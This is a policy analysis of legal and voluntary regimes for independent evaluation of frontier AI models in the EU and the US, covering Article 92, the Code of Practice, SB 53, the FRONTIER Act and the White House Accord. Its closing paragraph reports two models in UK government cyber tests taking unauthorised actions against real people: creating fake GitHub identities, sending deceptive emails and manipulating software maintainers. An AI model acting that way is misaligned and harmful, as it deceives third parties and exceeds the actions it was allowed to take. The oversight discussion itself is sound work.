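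Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself when documents from the developer don't settle whether the company has complied, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts for the evaluation. When it requests access, it must give its reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing. Its power to fine developers of these models began on August 2, 2026.

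METR already has a contract with the AI Office. If the Commission appointed METR to examine a model, METR would do familiar work, but with a legal power it has never had when working with Anthropic or OpenAI at their invitation.

But the Commission decides when to use this power. An academic who suspects that a model is dangerous can send in evidence but can't make the Commission test the model. The Act also protects confidential information and doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds. The Act's reach is least certain for models that a company uses only internally, because its duties apply mainly to models on the European market. Apollo Research sees some of the worst risks in this internal use.

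### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that accept the safety chapter agree to test a model with systemic risk themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it.

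Companies can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the full process. To qualify, its scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be no more than negligibly higher, and the company must know of no difference that would make it riskier. A much more capable model should therefore not qualify, but one with a smaller improvement could if the benchmarks are too easy to reveal the difference.

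The other case is when the company can't find a qualified evaluator after searching for at least 20 working days, for example through an open call. It must then account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. This exception is reasonable in a field with so few specialists, but a reluctant company could use it as an excuse to avoid outside evaluation. The company makes the first judgement about who is qualified, and if an evaluator turns down poor terms, the company may be free to proceed without one. It must justify the omission to the AI Office, which could ask whom it approached and what it offered them.

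The Code provides for more outside access once a model is on the market. Companies agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its chain of thought, and a version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing among applicants, and they can't train on the evaluators' questions without permission.

The companies also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 working days. This is close to the safe harbour that independent researchers have asked for, but it covers only evaluators the company has accepted. A graduate student testing the public product isn't protected. The "similarly safe" exception applies here too.

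The Code leaves open to interpretation what counts as "adequate" access. The AI Office could make this clearer by publishing examples of access it considers inadequate, perhaps based on Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels.

### Article 40 and chatbots

The Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data but not to models. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can protect the data, and use it to study systemic risks in the EU or ways of reducing them.

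If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or believes disclosure would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The regulator decides, unlike in a company's own research programme. The detailed procedure for non-public data took effect in October 2025. That December, the Commission fined X €120 million after a two-year investigation, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

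Article 40 does cover some chatbots because companies have built them into services the Commission had already designated. Grok on X is the clearest example. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the same law into the risks of X's use of Grok. A researcher could ask for data on how sexualised images made with Grok spread across X, but couldn't use Article 40 to test the next version of Grok before its release.

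A standalone chatbot comes under Article 40 only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold, and the Commission was then considering a designation. If a designation covered only search and not the rest of ChatGPT, researchers might get data on how it picks news sources but not on how it talks to lonely teenagers.

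### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and explain in it how they use third parties to assess that risk. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could meet this disclosure requirement by stating that no outside evaluators were involved.

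SB 53 makes some promises enforceable. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, for example if it skips outside testing it promised there. It can change the framework, but must publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. These rules give companies a reason to make vague promises, although customers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks.

Companies must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This requirement covers the period in which European law is least certain, but the state receives only the company's own description of the risks, and the requirement gives no one the right to check it.

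New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and sets up an office to oversee developers. Like California's law, it doesn't require companies to give outsiders access.

### The FRONTIER Act

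Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have proposed something much stronger. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would increase a developer's duties with its size. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), there would be two higher tiers, both measured over the previous three years:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit each year of whether it had followed it.
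- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

The newsletter Policy Gradients points out that the annual auditor would need only basic competence, not a licence. That auditor would check only whether the company follows its own framework. The IVO would instead apply a standard that requires a developer's safeguards to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

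This standard is very loose. An IVO that expects a model to cure several diseases could accept considerable danger in return. Each IVO would also propose its own tests and methods when applying for a licence. "Catastrophic" means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so housing discrimination would not count, however widespread.

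IVOs could see unredacted materials and records at any time, though the sponsors' summary doesn't mention running experiments on the models. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model, including the company's internal use of it. No evaluator now working inside an AI company can trigger a comparable process. Violating a suspension order could cost up to $10 million a day.

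The developer would still choose and pay its auditor under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill bars an annual auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, but allows payment for the work. One of the first disputes might be whether Accenture's Claude business counts as such an interest.

IVOs would face a stricter rule. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had spotted the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This would give IVOs good reason to look hard for problems, but also to fill their reports with every weakness they can imagine, in case one later proves serious.

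The department could use regulation to raise the coverage thresholds, but the bill gives it no power to lower them. If cheaper training let a small company build a dangerous model, Congress would have to lower the thresholds itself.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The summary lists California's and New York's laws and an Illinois bill, SB 315, as the bill's targets. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had found that the sponsors' earlier draft posed a similar threat to state laws. OpenAI also wanted a single national system. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes OpenAI's June blueprint as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the states' rules into federal law.

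This looks like a good trade if outside evaluation is the only concern, because neither California nor New York requires an audit. State attorneys general could also opt in to enforce the federal penalties, which provides some protection if a future administration loses interest in enforcing them.

The bill first has to pass Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it when the session ends on January 3, 2027. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the proposal's "aggressive auditing regime". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse.

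### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The administration has relied on promises instead. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

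Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that it mentions possible future laws or regulations, and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility.

The White House announced the companies' first deadlines on December 3, after meeting with them. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

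An audit needs criteria, but the companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Auditors hired early could usefully criticise a weak draft, but any who help write the standards and then assess the controls built on them would have the conflict of interest that Desai warned about.

The Accord and the December statement leave four important matters to the companies:

- **Selection.** Each company hires its own auditor, and nobody has defined who qualifies. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably name evaluators who already work with them.
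- **Scope.** The Accord asks the outsider to assess whether the controls work. The December statement asks for an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean much more. Neither sets a minimum level of access.
- **Publication.** The board committee gets the auditor's reports, but the public has no right to a summary or even to the auditor's name.
- **Penalties.** There are none, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no date by which to finish.

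A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review that nobody outside the company reads. The deadline may still help at companies that had no regular outside evaluator, because managers can find it hard to ignore an auditor with direct access to the board.

The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the Accord. At its first official meeting on October 15, it commissioned a report on AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has 120 days, until about February 12, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It is also building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders warned companies that delayed notification and a failure to take responsibility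 "will not be tolerated", but named no penalty.

### What government testers can and cannot do

Government testers can work with secrets that a private evaluator may not legally know. For example, a nuclear weapons expert at the US National Nuclear Security Administration can recognise that a chatbot's answer reveals something classified, while a tester without clearance might mistake it for textbook physics. Anthropic has worked with the agency on such tests since 2024. Governments can also act on what they learn in ways that private evaluators cannot. The Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June.

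Government testing institutes often need a developer's permission to examine its models. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. The Commerce Secretary established CAISI in its present form in 2025, and Congress has never given it legal powers of its own. Britain's institute has no legal right to unreleased models either, so Anthropic could decline to give it early access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

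A president can also change what the government tests. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which included a measure of how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. That is a fair thing to test, but the choice suited the administration, which had called for such research. The British or Indian government might reasonably want to know which political narratives American models repeat.

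Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' abilities in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order rules out a mandatory licence.

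Thirty days is longer than METR or UK AISI has usually had. But a threshold based on hacking could miss a model whose main danger is biological, or one that is good at deceiving its developer. In August, the administration agreed on a framework for these reviews with leading companies. Reports suggest that the framework covers national security risks more generally, but this is hard to confirm because the government decided not to publish it.

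*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes several of the framework's reported terms. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, not early checkpoints. The framework seems to leave out models with published weights, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington. While officials review a model, the developer would limit its own employees' access to it. This limit would briefly reduce the risks of internal use, although staff might already have been using the model for months.

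Secrecy takes away much of the public benefit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI rules, objected that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street think tank, who usually opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both complaints can be right, because the public can't tell whether a voluntary review was any good, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse one.

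Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI "where it can be seen and questioned". There is a good case for keeping some test questions classified, since a detailed test of bioweapons knowledge could help an attacker. But that risk doesn't explain why the public can't know which companies took part, how long the testing lasted, or whether a company released a model against the testers' advice.

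Government testers can make serious mistakes too. Nolan reported that during cybersecurity tests by UK AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and manipulated the people who maintain real software. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards, and it has since begun building new network controls and live monitoring. It also disclosed the incident publicly, but it isn't clear that the unpublished American framework would require anyone to do so.
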